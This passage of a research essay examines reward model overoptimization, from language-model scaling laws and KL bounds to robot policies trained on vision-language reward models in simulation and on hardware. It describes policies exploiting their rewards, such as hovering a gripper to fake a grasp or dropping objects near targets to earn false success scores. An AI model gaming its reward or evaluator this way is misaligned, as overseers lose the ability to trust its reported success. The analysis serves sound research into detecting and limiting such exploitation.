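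Why does quality fall at all, instead of levelling off? Random errors in the reward model aren't enough to explain it. If the learned reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, then selecting for a higher learned reward still raises the expected gold reward, by a fraction

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

of the increase. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to a change in the kind of response the policy produces. Suppose longer answers were usually better in the reward model's training data. The reward model may go on preferring longer answers far beyond the lengths it was trained on, where the extra length no longer helps. The analogue for a robot is a camera view unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

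### What moves the peak

Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their curves peaked later and higher. More labels helped too, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

The size of the policy mattered little. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for newer models of three sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, trained on medical questions against a weak grader. The share of newly awarded credit that was undeserved rose by about 25 percentage points at each size. On this evidence, a larger VLA would not necessarily exploit a given reward model sooner, though neither experiment involved a robot.

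Whether the fall is visible at all can depend on label quality. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reproduced the curves of Gao and colleagues with open models. Its best-of-n experiments could not reach a very high n, and overoptimization was hard to see until the experimenters corrupted 25% of the labels. This is about the best support for premise 3 in the language-model literature, since limited optimization against a decent reward model looked harmless. But it also shows that a worse reward model can easily remove that protection.

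A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set also doesn't show where the policy's true performance will peak. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained story-writing policies against two kinds of judge. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories, but judges that answered immediately produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons, according to a larger gold judge. With one reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. A policy trained against an untrained version of that judge had a rating of 542 at the same step. The two kinds of judge also differed in their training, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. Still, a robot reward model that does well on a benchmark of recorded videos could fail in the same way once a policy trains against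 it.

Many training methods subtract a penalty proportional to the KL from the reward, so that the policy stays near its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that penalized and unpenalized runs reached the same gold reward at a given KL, so the penalty worked like stopping early. The learned reward was higher at that KL in the penalized run, which widened the gap between learned and gold reward.

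They were less sure of this result than of their others. In *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, a forum discussion of the paper, Gao (posting as leogao) wrote that the result was sensitive to the training settings. He guessed that the gap was wider because penalized runs take many more steps to reach the same KL. If he is right, two policies with the same KL can differ in how thoroughly they have exploited the reward, depending on how long they trained.

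According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the penalty is blunt because it limits how far a policy moves but not in which direction. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent language models are trained without such a penalty.

The penalty may hardly matter in a short run. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) describes an experiment with a reward model altered to give higher rewards for two formatting features. Over the first 30 training steps, the policy adopted the formatting equally fast whether the penalty was weak or four times as strong. In runs of 400 steps, the penalty's strength affected only where the change levelled off. If robots behave similarly, a short hardware run could end before its penalty has had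 much effect, and its short length would protect it from reward exploitation.

### Overoptimization without a reward model or new samples

Direct alignment algorithms train a language model on stored pairs of responses, without a separate reward model. The training makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three of these algorithms on 92,000 pairs of summaries, using models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-4 served as the gold judge, comparing each model's summaries with those in the dataset.

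Quality again rose and then fell as the KL grew. Runs with loose KL limits often did best after only a quarter of the data. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the curve remains unsettled. The largest model, however, showed little or no overoptimization with IPO, an algorithm that aims for a fixed margin between the two responses.

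These policies never generated a response during training, so they can't have found an exploit by searching for one. Rafailov and colleagues explain the fall with a small example. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. For DPO, the best known of the three algorithms, a policy that splits evenly between those two responses has the lowest possible loss, but so does a policy that always gives the third response, which nobody has rated.

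This weakens the link between episodes and exploitation that premises 2 and 3 rely on. A robot that trains many times on a small store of episodes could also drift towards actions that the store doesn't cover. Unlike the language models in these experiments, though, the robot soon tries the new action and the reward model scores the result. That helps if the result looks like a failure on camera, but not if the reward model scores a failure as a success.

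### How much optimization the labels can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias supplied one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026). They trained reward models with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n could reach with each reward model.

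That peak rose very slowly with the number of comparisons, M. For the smallest reward model, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Across all model sizes, the √(log M) curve explained at least 97% of the variance with clean labels, and between 94.7% and 96.3% when Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed about a third of the labels. Log M fit almost as well as √(log M), and slightly better in two of the noisy tests, so the experiments give stronger evidence for slow growth than for the square root.

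The formula comes from a simplified model in which the gold rewards of different responses are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Aouad and colleagues proved that a policy with a KL budget of K nats can gain at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The two quantities inside the minimum are separate limits. The one involving K arises because good responses are rare. Under a normal distribution, responses at least z standard deviations above average have a probability of roughly exp(−z²/2), so concentrating on them requires a KL divergence of about z²/2 nats from the original distribution. A limit of K nats therefore allows a gain of about σ√(2K).

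The labels limit the gain for a different reason. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. In this model the labels contain no information about any other response, so choosing an unlabelled one gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best labelled response, and the highest of m normal draws lies at most about σ√(2 log m) above the mean.

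Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), moving the policy further can't raise the maximum gain. A smaller K leaves information in the labels unused, and a larger one risks optimizing the reward model's errors. K should therefore grow like log M. If p is 1 in 1,000, 300,000 comparisons support a K of about 6.4 nats, and ten times as many support only 2.3 nats more.

The bound is an upper limit and does not itself predict that quality will fall. The data also come from best-of-n sampling and a related method that reweights responses the initial policy has already produced. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with policy training to future work.

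For a robot, M is the number of labelled comparisons used to train the reward model, which is separate from the number of episodes the robot runs. With a fixed reward model, longer training raises K but not the amount of optimization that the labels can support. This is the part of the theory that most favours short runs. That would change if a robot fleet's episodes also produced new labels. Gao and colleagues calculated that retraining the reward model k times, at equal intervals of d, would add b d log k to the final gold reward, assuming that a and b stayed the same.

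### Converting episodes into nats

To place a robot run on any of these curves, one has to convert its sample budget into KL. Best-of-n offers an obvious way to do it. Imagine a laboratory that lets an untrained policy attempt a task n times and keeps only the attempt with the highest score. If no two attempts can tie, the KL between this procedure and the original policy is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

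The formula follows from ranking every attempt the policy could make from worst to best, with positions u running from 0 to 1. The original policy is equally likely to land at any position. The best of n attempts lands at u with density n uⁿ⁻¹, because any one of the n attempts can land there and the other n − 1 must fall below it. The KL is the average of log(n uⁿ⁻¹) over this new distribution, in which log u averages −1/n.

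The last column of the table uses the log(1/p) rule to give the rarest outcome that a policy could make certain with that much KL.

| Attempts | KL in nats | Rarest outcome it could make certain |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.9 | 1 in 19 |
| 500 | 5.2 | 1 in 184 |
| 5,040 | 7.5 | 1 in 1,854 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 1 in 368,000 |

By this conversion, the simulated drawer run had only 2.3 nats more available than a hardware run of 500 episodes, even though it had ten times as many attempts. The last column is also close to the earlier estimates of the rarest exploit that a run will probably find by chance. This is expected because best-of-n only searches the initial policy's behaviour, so the conversion mostly restates premise 2 in different units.

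Robot rewards also tie constantly, so the formula overestimates the KL. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives it only as an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which the true KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.7 nats, however large n is. If a yes-or-no reward model passes a tenth of all episodes, choosing the best of a million amounts to picking a passing episode at random, and the KL can't exceed log 10, or 2.3 nats.

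More seriously, this conversion puts no limit on a policy that learns. Best-of-n can only choose among complete attempts by the initial policy, whereas reinforcement learning changes individual decisions and then collects its next episodes with the changed policy. The KL over an episode is the sum of the KLs at each decision, averaged over the situations the trained policy encounters. The physics of the scene adds nothing to the sum because it is the same for both policies.

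The policy in the simulated drawer task made 75 decisions per episode. If training shifts each decision by 0.1 nats, the total is 7.5 nats, as much as choosing the best of 5,040 attempts. A shift of 0.1 nats is small. Many robot policies choose an action by adding normally distributed noise of standard deviation s to a preferred movement. Moving the preferred value of one such command by δ, with the noise unchanged, gives a KL of

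δ²/(2s²),

so 0.1 nats corresponds to a change of about 0.45 standard deviations. Nothing in this arithmetic requires thousands of episodes. A few dozen might do, if the updates are large enough and mostly push in the same direction.

Published hardware results also imply a minimum KL. Sorting episodes into successes and failures discards information and so can only lower the KL between two policies, which means that a change in success rate sets a floor for the KL over whole episodes. In the bowl task of Liang and colleagues, the success rate under Robometer rose from 20% to 85%. If those rates are accurate, the policy moved by at least

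0.85 log(0.85/0.20) + 0.15 log(0.15/0.80) ≈ 1.0 nats

in about 40 minutes. The same calculation gives at least 0.8 nats for the rise from 30% to 90% that Zhai and colleagues reported. The true values are probably much higher, because the robot will also have changed its speed, path and grip in ways that success rates don't capture.

However, a large KL does not prove that a policy has exploited its reward. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting either the learned reward or the gold reward. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal. In their experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same stage of optimization or overoptimization, and they advise against using KL to compare different methods. A robot's policy that has moved by 7.5 nats may therefore be further from the peak than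 the best of 5,040 attempts would be.

Someone in the forum discussion asked why the paper used KL rather than, say, the number of episodes. Gao answered that earlier work had used KL and that it puts a hard limit on how much a model's outputs can change, which the number of episodes does not do.

Within a single training set-up, though, run length does matter. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. If a robot's policy followed the same pattern, stopping after a tenth of the steps would leave about a hundredth of the KL. This supports premise 3 much better than the best-of-n conversion does, but only when the short and long runs use the same algorithm and settings. Most hardware methods also replay stored data, so a run with few episodes can still contain a very large number of updates.

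We can also measure optimization by how far the learned reward has risen. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against learned reward than when they plotted it against KL. By this measure, some hardware runs are heavily optimized. If a robot's reward model scores nine in ten attempts as successes, the robot has little learned reward left to gain, even if it trained for only 50 episodes.

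### When a small KL does not protect

Even a policy that has hardly moved can, in theory, collect a huge learned reward without doing any better. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved this for reward models whose errors are heavy-tailed. An error X is heavy-tailed if the chance of a very large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential, or formally if

e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0.

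The proof works by making extreme errors slightly more common. Take a large threshold t and raise the probability of an error above t to c/t. Since each such error is worth at least t, together they add about c or more to the average reward. The cost in KL is approximately

(c/t) log[(c/t)/P(X > t)].

Suppose c is 10 and P(X > t) is t⁻³, which is heavy-tailed. With a threshold of 1,000, the policy has to produce an error above the threshold in 1% of its outputs, which requires a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. With a threshold of 100,000, it needs such an error in only 0.01% of outputs, and the KL divergence falls to about 0.002 nats. In both cases, the reward rises by at least about 10. If P(X > t) is e⁻ᵗ instead, which is light-tailed, the same gain requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats however high the threshold is.

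Kwa and colleagues also proved a reassuring result for light-tailed errors. If those errors are independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty lets true quality grow without limit.

They tested two language reward models to see which case applies in practice. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model would wrongly score highly. Producing the best example 1% of the time would require about 13 nats and raise the average reward by only 0.026.

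Light-tailed errors should have prevented the falls that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the falls happened because the errors are not independent of quality. In their example, the reward model makes errors only on responses of middling quality. Pushing the learned reward ever higher then selects responses with those errors, and true quality falls back to its average, even though the errors are light-tailed.

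The heavy-tail theorem mostly doesn't apply to robot rewards, because scores such as Robometer's probabilities and RoboReward's grades are bounded. A single false positive therefore can't be worth as much as a thousand successes. The theorem about policies also assumes that an action always has the same result. That is true of adding a word to a text, but a robot's gripper sometimes slips.

The independence assumption, however, fails for robots whenever the reward is yes-or-no, because a false positive can occur only in an episode that failed. Whether the reward model errs upwards therefore depends on true success, so the reassuring theorem doesn't apply to robots either.

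For tasks that either succeed or fail, Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives a simpler guarantee. The true success rate can't change by more than √(KL/2), regardless of the reward model. That limit is 10 percentage points at 0.02 nats per episode, but it reaches 100 points at 2 nats and then guarantees nothing. The guarantee is of little practical use because it limits improvements too, so a robot held to 0.02 nats could not have learned the bowl task.

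### What carries over to robots

As with language models, a robot's true performance will probably rise and then fall during optimization, and better reward models will probably delay the fall. This pattern has appeared with several algorithms, with model families from different developers, and with both human-like and machine judges of quality, so it is unlikely to depend on some quirk of text. Stopping early should also help a robot for the same reason it helps a language model, provided the run stops before the peak.

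Gao and colleagues trained their reward models on responses from the initial policy, so at zero KL, where the curves start, the policy was producing the kind of text that the reward model had learned to judge. A robot with a general-purpose reward model may not have this advantage. Its camera angle, gripper and kitchen may all be new to the reward model before training starts, and KL from the initial policy does not measure that difference. In the bowl task, for example, RoboReward produced frequent false positives within a short run. The language-model curves also set the initial policy's reward to zero, so they show how performance changes but not how many mistakes the reward model was already rewarding.

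Bounded scores should also change the shape of the decline in true success. A language model can usually raise its learned reward a little further by making a response longer or more elaborate. But if a robot's reward model gives the same passing score to a correct episode and a false positive, training doesn't directly favor either one. True success then falls only if the false positive has some other advantage, such as being easier to repeat or ending sooner, which makes it worth more when the discount factor reduces later rewards. Without such an advantage, true success may level off below 100%.

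KL is harder to interpret on a robot. The same change in movement can give very different KLs, depending on how noisy the actions are. For normally distributed actions, shifting a command by 1 millimetre gives a KL of 0.5 nats if the noise has a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, and 50 nats if the standard deviation is 0.1 millimetres. The consequences of a movement also vary. Reaching slightly higher may make no difference, or it may put the gripper on the handle of the wrong drawer. Laidlaw and colleagues showed that a KL penalty on actions can fail to prevent reward hacking, and proposed instead limiting changes in which states the policy visits.

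Premise 3 is therefore plausible for two runs that use the same robot, algorithm and reward model and differ only in length. It does not follow from the number of episodes alone, and the language-model curves can't show where the peak lies for any particular robot. Finding the peak would require measuring true success at intervals during training and measuring how a robot policy's failures grow with KL.

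## Training runs compared in simulation and on physical robots

Premise 4 is meant to explain why reward exploitation looks milder on physical robots than in simulation, but that difference must first be established. The best test would be to run the same task, with the same reward model and training algorithm, in both settings and count how often the policy scored high but failed the task. Published experiments only approximate this comparison.

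### Early cases from simulation

The robot claw mentioned earlier, which hovered between a camera and an object, comes from work that Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2017. They trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of short video clips, then used it to train a simulated robot. The people saw a flat image, so a claw in front of the object looked much like a claw around it. The researchers dealt with this by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge.

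A physical arm filmed by one camera could block the view in the same way, and a rough movement would be enough to do it. The simulator mattered because it made repeated practice easy.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt studied how reward exploitation changes as agents become more capable. They used four simulated environments, including highway traffic and blood-sugar control, with rewards that differed slightly from the true objective. They varied the size of the policy network, the precision of its actions, the noise in its observations and the length of training. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true objective.

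Sometimes the policy's behavior changed suddenly as its network grew. In one traffic simulation, the policy controlled a car joining a highway. The flawed reward was the average speed of all the cars, while the true aim was a short average commute. Policies with small networks merged into the traffic, but those above a certain size learned to stop the car before merging, which kept the highway moving fast but left that car stuck.

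These sudden shifts make short runs harder to interpret, because a run can look normal until shortly before the policy finds a much better exploit. Policy size also mattered in the traffic experiments, though it made little difference in the language-model experiments. A large pretrained policy trained on hardware might therefore reach an exploit that a smaller one would miss in the same number of episodes.

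### Learning from scratch with eleven reward models

*SOLE-R1* comes closest to a direct comparison because it uses the same reward models in four simulators and on a physical robot. Schroeder and colleagues trained policies on 40 tasks, including lifting a cube, turning on a stove and opening a drawer. Six tasks used a Franka arm, and the rest ran in the simulators RoboSuite, ManiSkill, Meta-World and LIBERO. Every policy began by moving at random, without demonstrations, and its only reward was the reward model's running estimate of progress.

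One of the eleven reward models was the paper's own and shares its name. It is a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters that writes a short explanation of what has changed in the video before giving a score. Three others were general-purpose models: GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained partly on robotics data. The remaining seven specialize in scoring robot videos and include Robometer, RoboReward and VLAC.

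Policies trained with SOLE-R1's rewards reached at least 50% true success on 24 of the 40 tasks, including at least one on the Franka. Policies trained with GPT-5's rewards did so on 7 tasks, and those trained with Gemini's on 5. The specialized reward models produced almost no success outside Meta-World, where Robometer, RoboReward and ReWiND exceeded 40% on four tasks.

VLAC and Robometer did poorly in *SOLE-R1* even though both had worked well in the hardware runs described earlier. The policies in those earlier runs could already do the task some of the time, while the policies in *SOLE-R1* started from scratch. So comparing the earlier hardware runs with these mostly simulated ones would make hardware look much safer than simulation, even if the setting made no difference.

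A policy can fail without exploiting its reward, so Schroeder and colleagues plotted each final policy's perceived success against its true success. Perceived success is the highest progress score in an episode, averaged over episodes. True success is calculated the same way from the ground-truth reward. Policies trained with GPT-5 or Gemini mostly failed by exploiting the reward, with high perceived success but low true success. Policies trained with SOLE-R1 more often failed because the reward signal was weak, with low scores on both measures. The plot leaves out RoboReward because it doesn't score progress within an episode.

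On the project's website, Schroeder and colleagues give lifting a cube as an example of exploitation. They also reviewed 100 episodes from simulation and hardware by hand and sorted the reward models' errors by type. False detections of success made up 42% of the errors for GPT-5, 38% for Gemini-3-Pro, 35% for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and 9% for SOLE-R1. SOLE-R1's most common error, at 34%, was missing a brief event such as a latch releasing.

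The general-purpose vision-language models often mistook a hidden object for a lifted one, or a nearby gripper for a grasp, and policies learned to create views that produced these mistakes. Gemini made these mistakes even though its prompt asked it not to overestimate progress and to give a conservative estimate when unsure. The policies misled the models in nearly the same way that the hovering claw misled human judges in 2017.

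However, the perceived-success measure takes the highest score in each episode, so one mistaken frame is enough to give the whole episode a high score. If a reward model wrongly gave full marks to 5% of frames at random, about 64% of 20-frame episodes would contain at least one such frame, even if the policy had learned nothing. A high perceived score shows that the reward model is wrong about the final policy. To show that training made those errors more common, researchers would need to take the same measurement on the untrained policy.

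### How the reward's design can favour a false score

Schroeder and colleagues' reward design may have made exploitation easier. They rewarded the policy at every step for its current progress. They also tested rewarding changes in progress, but found the simpler version sufficient. With rewards for current progress, a robot can earn the same false score repeatedly by staying still.

On the Franka, an episode lasted 20 steps and the discount factor was 0.9. If a policy did the task correctly and its score rose steadily from 5 on the first step to 100 on the last, its discounted return would be about 318, ignoring clipping and rescaling. If another policy earned nothing for three steps, then reached a pose that the reward model wrongly scored at 60 and held it until the end, its return would be about 364. A policy can therefore learn the wrong behaviour when a failure scores fairly well and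 happens early, even if the reward model doesn't mistake it for a complete success.

When SOLE-R1 misjudged progress from misleading appearances, such as a gripper near a handle, it usually gave moderate scores rather than full marks. This keeps perceived success low on the plot, but moderate scores could still hold a policy back.

Errors can also carry over from one step to the next. SOLE-R1, GPT-5 and Gemini each received their own previous estimate with the new images. An overestimate could therefore make the next estimate too high, which would give the robot more reward for the same mistake. To make SOLE-R1 less dependent on its previous estimate, Schroeder and colleagues withheld it in 30% of the training examples.

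### How different the hardware runs were

The Franka robot took about 1,500 actions an hour, so the two-hour runs with SOLE-R1 contained about 3,000 actions, or 150 episodes. Schroeder and colleagues don't state the total length of the simulation runs, but the settings suggest that they contained far more actions. In three of the four simulators, the random noise added to the policy's actions shrank over 500,000 steps. A simulation run of that length would contain more than 160 times as many actions as a hardware run.

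Comparing the number of actions overstates the difference in how much the robots explored. Each action on the Franka lasted a second and could move the hand up to 20 centimetres along each axis. For three of the tasks, the hand had to stay inside a 20-centimetre cube, so a single action could move it across the whole workspace. The gripper's orientation was also fixed, whereas the simulated robots could usually turn theirs. A robot moving at random would find the right behaviour and many simple exploits much sooner with the Franka's setup than in a simulator with smaller steps and more freedom of movement.

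The hardware tasks were simple too. In one, the robot only had to touch a strawberry at some point in the episode. In another, it had to push a can to within a centimetre of a cube. Other tasks were picking up the can and opening or closing a drawer. A policy that has learned to touch the strawberry would gain little by exploiting the reward, and one that still hasn't learned after 150 episodes may have had too little training.

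Runs with GPT-5 and Gemini rewards took up to five hours, mostly because the reward models were slow. In a speed test, GPT-5 took about 9 seconds per frame and Gemini about 8, compared with 1 second for SOLE-R1. To save time, Schroeder and colleagues used GPT-5 and Gemini to score only 10 of the 20 frames in each physical-robot episode. The two models also received only the over-the-shoulder view, while SOLE-R1 received the wrist camera view as well. When the researchers had earlier given GPT-5 and Gemini both views in one image, the models' output sometimes described several robots.

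A second camera could make occlusion harder to exploit, because an object hidden in one view may be visible in the other. However, GPT-5 and Gemini did worse with the wrist view in a separate test on ten simulated tasks, so adding a camera alone would probably not have fixed their rewards.

The written analysis of failures combines the hardware tasks with the simulated ones, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5 and Gemini rewards led to less exploitation on the Franka, or whether the failures there came from weak signal instead. Each hardware result also comes from a single training run, compared with three per task in simulation, so even a clear difference on one hardware task could be due to chance.

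### Changing only the reward model

The same study gives good evidence that exploitation can change a lot even when the simulator, policy and training algorithm stay the same. Schroeder and colleagues retrained SOLE-R1 without parts of its training data, then repeated the reinforcement-learning experiments with the same settings.

The full training data included many robot failures. For simulated videos, the researchers inserted random actions into successful demonstrations, so that the robot missed an object or dropped it halfway. They could not do this with recordings of physical robots, so they played sections of those videos backwards so that the robot appeared to undo its progress.

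Removing the failures made with random actions, while keeping the reversed videos, made reward exploitation much more common. Policies learned to hover near the target or line up with it, and the reward model scored this as progress. Removing the general training data on spatial relations and changes over time also increased exploitation. Removing the written explanations instead made the scores flatter and noisier, and more policies failed because the reward signal was weak.

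A reward model trained without any realistic near misses can be much easier to exploit, even with the same number of training episodes. If a simulation study and a hardware study use different reward models, a difference in their results could come from the reward models instead of the number of episodes.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which false positives misdirected a simulated policy. The robot had to pick up a nut and fit it onto a peg. The only reward came from an off-the-shelf vision-language model, which was used to judge from video whether the task was complete. Over five runs, the predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

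Without a more careful instruction, the reward model often reported success while the robot was still picking up the nut. Picking up the nut is a necessary part of the task, so any policy that made progress would soon encounter the false reward. Premise 2 therefore fails here too.

Gumbsch and colleagues' remedy, called Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction before training begins. They cut each demonstration into clips that start at the beginning and end at different moments, so that most clips show an unfinished task. A second vision-language model then looks at the first one's mistakes and proposes a new instruction. The search keeps the instruction with the highest value of

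TNR + 0.01 × TPR,

where TNR is the fraction of unfinished clips that the reward model correctly rejects, and TPR is the fraction of finished clips that it accepts. By this measure, wrongly accepting one more unfinished clip in a hundred is as bad as missing every success. An instruction that rejects everything scores 1.00, just below the perfect score of 1.01, and the search rarely recovers once it finds one. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore repeat the search from several starting points and keep the best result.

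The improved instructions produced better policies in simulation, and a Franka arm also learned to put a lid on a pot with rewards from a vision-language model. But the unfinished clips all come from demonstrations that eventually succeeded, and they never show the robot handling the wrong object or blocking the camera. An instruction could therefore pass this test and still allow those exploits.

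### False positives on a physical robot

The bowl experiment described earlier shows that false positives can be just as common on physical robots as in simulation. In the two 10,000-step runs that Liang and colleagues compared, 45 of RoboReward's 51 reported successes were false, while all 18 of Robometer's were real.

The counts also give a range for the number of episodes, because a declared success ended an episode at once and all other episodes ran for the full 240 steps. If each declared success was a separate episode, the RoboReward run had between 51 and 92 episodes, depending on how quickly those 51 ended. Between about half and nine-tenths of that run's episodes therefore ended in a false positive. By the same calculation, the Robometer run had between 42 and 59 episodes.

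The reward gave the robot an incentive to seek these endings, because a quick mistake could earn more than a slower success. The robot lost one point at each step unless the reward model classified it as a success, and the progress score could at best cancel that loss. Leaving progress scores and discounting aside, an episode that ran to the limit earned −240. An episode that ended at step 60 because the robot picked up the wrong object earned −59, and one that ended at step 120 with the bowl correctly on the table earned −119.

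False positives also made it harder to collect true positives. The initial policy succeeded 20% of the time, so even without improving it should have produced about 10 to 18 successes in that many episodes. RoboReward recorded only 6. It may have missed some, but a likely reason is that false positives ended many episodes before the robot could finish moving the bowl.

The policy trained with RoboReward still improved, so the exploitation was milder than in the nut task, where the simulated robot never succeeded. But the policy finished 30 percentage points below the one trained with Robometer, a serious gap for a run of fewer than a hundred episodes.

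A second experiment went worse. The robot had to put a toy ear of corn in a pot and then put on the lid, and the reward model determined when it could move on to the lid. The initial policy often dropped the corn near the pot, and RoboReward often gave this a full score. Another 10,000 steps of training with RoboReward left true success at 20%, and the policy often dropped the corn into various parts of the dish rack instead of the pot. Training with Robometer's rewards raised true success to 70%.

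In this run too, the reward favoured the mistake. Not counting the progress score, the robot lost two points per step in the first stage and one in the second. Dropping the corn near the pot could therefore halve the penalty for each later step. An episode lasted at most 400 steps, so the run may have contained as few as 25 episodes. A simulated run of that length would look far too short to provide any evidence about reward exploitation.

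Liang and colleagues don't report how often the robot handled the wrong object before and after training, so the bowl experiment doesn't show whether the policy learned to produce false positives or would have made the same mistakes anyway. The corn experiment has the same problem. Both experiments do show that a badly wrong reward can harm a hardware run within 10,000 steps, so short runs aren't always safe.

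The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to RoboReward. Lee and colleagues designed it to score whole episodes, but Liang and colleagues had it score partial videos and stopped as soon as it gave the maximum score, so it had many more chances to make a mistake. Liang and colleagues also used the 4-billion-parameter version, which is less accurate than the 8-billion-parameter version on Lee and colleagues' benchmark.

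### Hardware runs with human rewards for comparison

Lee and colleagues used the larger version of RoboReward as they had intended, and the results were better. They trained a small WidowX arm on two tasks, moving a toy monkey onto a yellow towel and pulling open a drawer. The robot started from a policy trained on demonstrations. Each run lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per episode, so it included at least 86 episodes.

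Each task was repeated with three sources of reward: a person, RoboReward and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. On the monkey task, success rose from 5% to 75% with a person giving the rewards, 50% with RoboReward and 10% with Gemini. On the drawer task, it rose from 10% to 90% with a person, 80% with RoboReward and 45% with Gemini.

This is one of the most informative hardware experiments because it includes a comparison with a human reward. With that reward, the robot learned both tasks within 6,000 steps, so run length alone can't explain the low scores under Gemini. The starting policy, algorithm and number of steps were the same, so the reward is the most likely cause.

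Lee and colleagues examined three of Gemini's errors on episodes from the physical robot by asking it to describe the videos. In one, the arm toppled to the right of the drawer handle and the drawer stayed shut, but Gemini gave 5 out of 5 and described the gripper closing around the handle and pulling. In another, the robot opened the drawer, but Gemini gave 2 out of 5, and its description stopped before the drawer moved. In the third, the robot was still holding the monkey above the towel when the video ended, but Gemini gave 5 out of 5 and described the robot putting the monkey down.

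These errors could have held back learning in two different ways. Suppose the reward model passes a fraction a of successful episodes and a fraction b of failed ones. If the policy's true success rate is s, its average reward is

b + (a − b)s.

If the reward model accepts successes more often than failures, and accepts every kind of failure equally often, the policy still gets more reward by succeeding more often. The errors make the reward less informative and slow learning, but the policy can't exploit them. Exploitation becomes possible when the reward model accepts some kinds of failure more often than others. For example, if it usually accepts a monkey held above the towel, the policy can raise its reward by learning to hold the monkey there.

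Lee and colleagues report neither a false-positive rate nor a measure of perceived success for these runs, so Gemini's poor result on the monkey task could come from exploitation, a weak signal or both. The false negative on the open drawer is evidence of a weak signal, while the hovering monkey could easily be an exploit. A record of Gemini's scores during training would probably show which explanation is right.

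RoboReward's own errors also reduced performance. Its policies ended up 25 percentage points below the human-rewarded policy on the monkey task and 10 points below on the drawer task, although these gaps are uncertain with 20 trials per result.

Lee and colleagues also ran experiments in simulation, using the same family of training algorithm on three tasks from the Robomimic benchmark. They trained a vision-language model to predict progress on those tasks, and policies trained on its scores did nearly as well as policies trained on the simulator's true reward. If anything, the reward errors did less damage in simulation than on hardware, even though the simulated runs were much larger. The simulated robots collected 24,000 to 32,000 steps before training started, at least four times as many as in an entire hardware run.

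A difference in training data, rather than simulation itself, could explain this result. The reward model used in simulation had been trained on videos of the same three tasks, while RoboReward had not been trained on either hardware task. But the result is still the opposite of what premise 4 is meant to explain, and it comes from a single team using similar methods in both settings.

Lee and colleagues found that reward models with smaller errors on a fixed set of simulated videos led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. This relationship may not hold for reward models used in other ways. GPT-5 ranked third of 22 models on their benchmark of recorded robot videos, ahead of the smaller RoboReward model. But in *SOLE-R1*, policies trained from scratch on GPT-5's scores mostly ended up exploiting those scores.

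### The two settings side by side

The table lists the main results. A false positive is an episode that the reward model labeled a success although the robot failed, so "45 of 51" means that 45 of the 51 episodes labeled successes were failures. Calculating the chance that a failed episode is labeled a success would instead require a count of all failed episodes. Episode counts marked "computed" were calculated from step limits or running times.

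| Reward | Task and setting | Episodes | False positives | True success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLE-R1 | 40 tasks, simulation and hardware | about 150 per hardware run (computed) | no rate reported | at least 50% on 24 tasks |
| GPT-5 | same 40 tasks | not reported | no rate reported | at least 50% on 7 tasks |
| Gemini | same 40 tasks | not reported | no rate reported | at least 50% on 5 tasks |
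| Off-the-shelf model, plain instruction | nut on peg, simulation | not reported | frequent, no rate given | none |
| Robometer | bowl, hardware | 42 to 59 (computed) | 0 of 18 | 20% to 85% |
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | bowl, hardware | 51 to 92 (computed) | 45 of 51 | 20% to 55% |
| Robometer | corn and lid, hardware | at least 25 (computed) | rare, no rate given | 20% to 70% |
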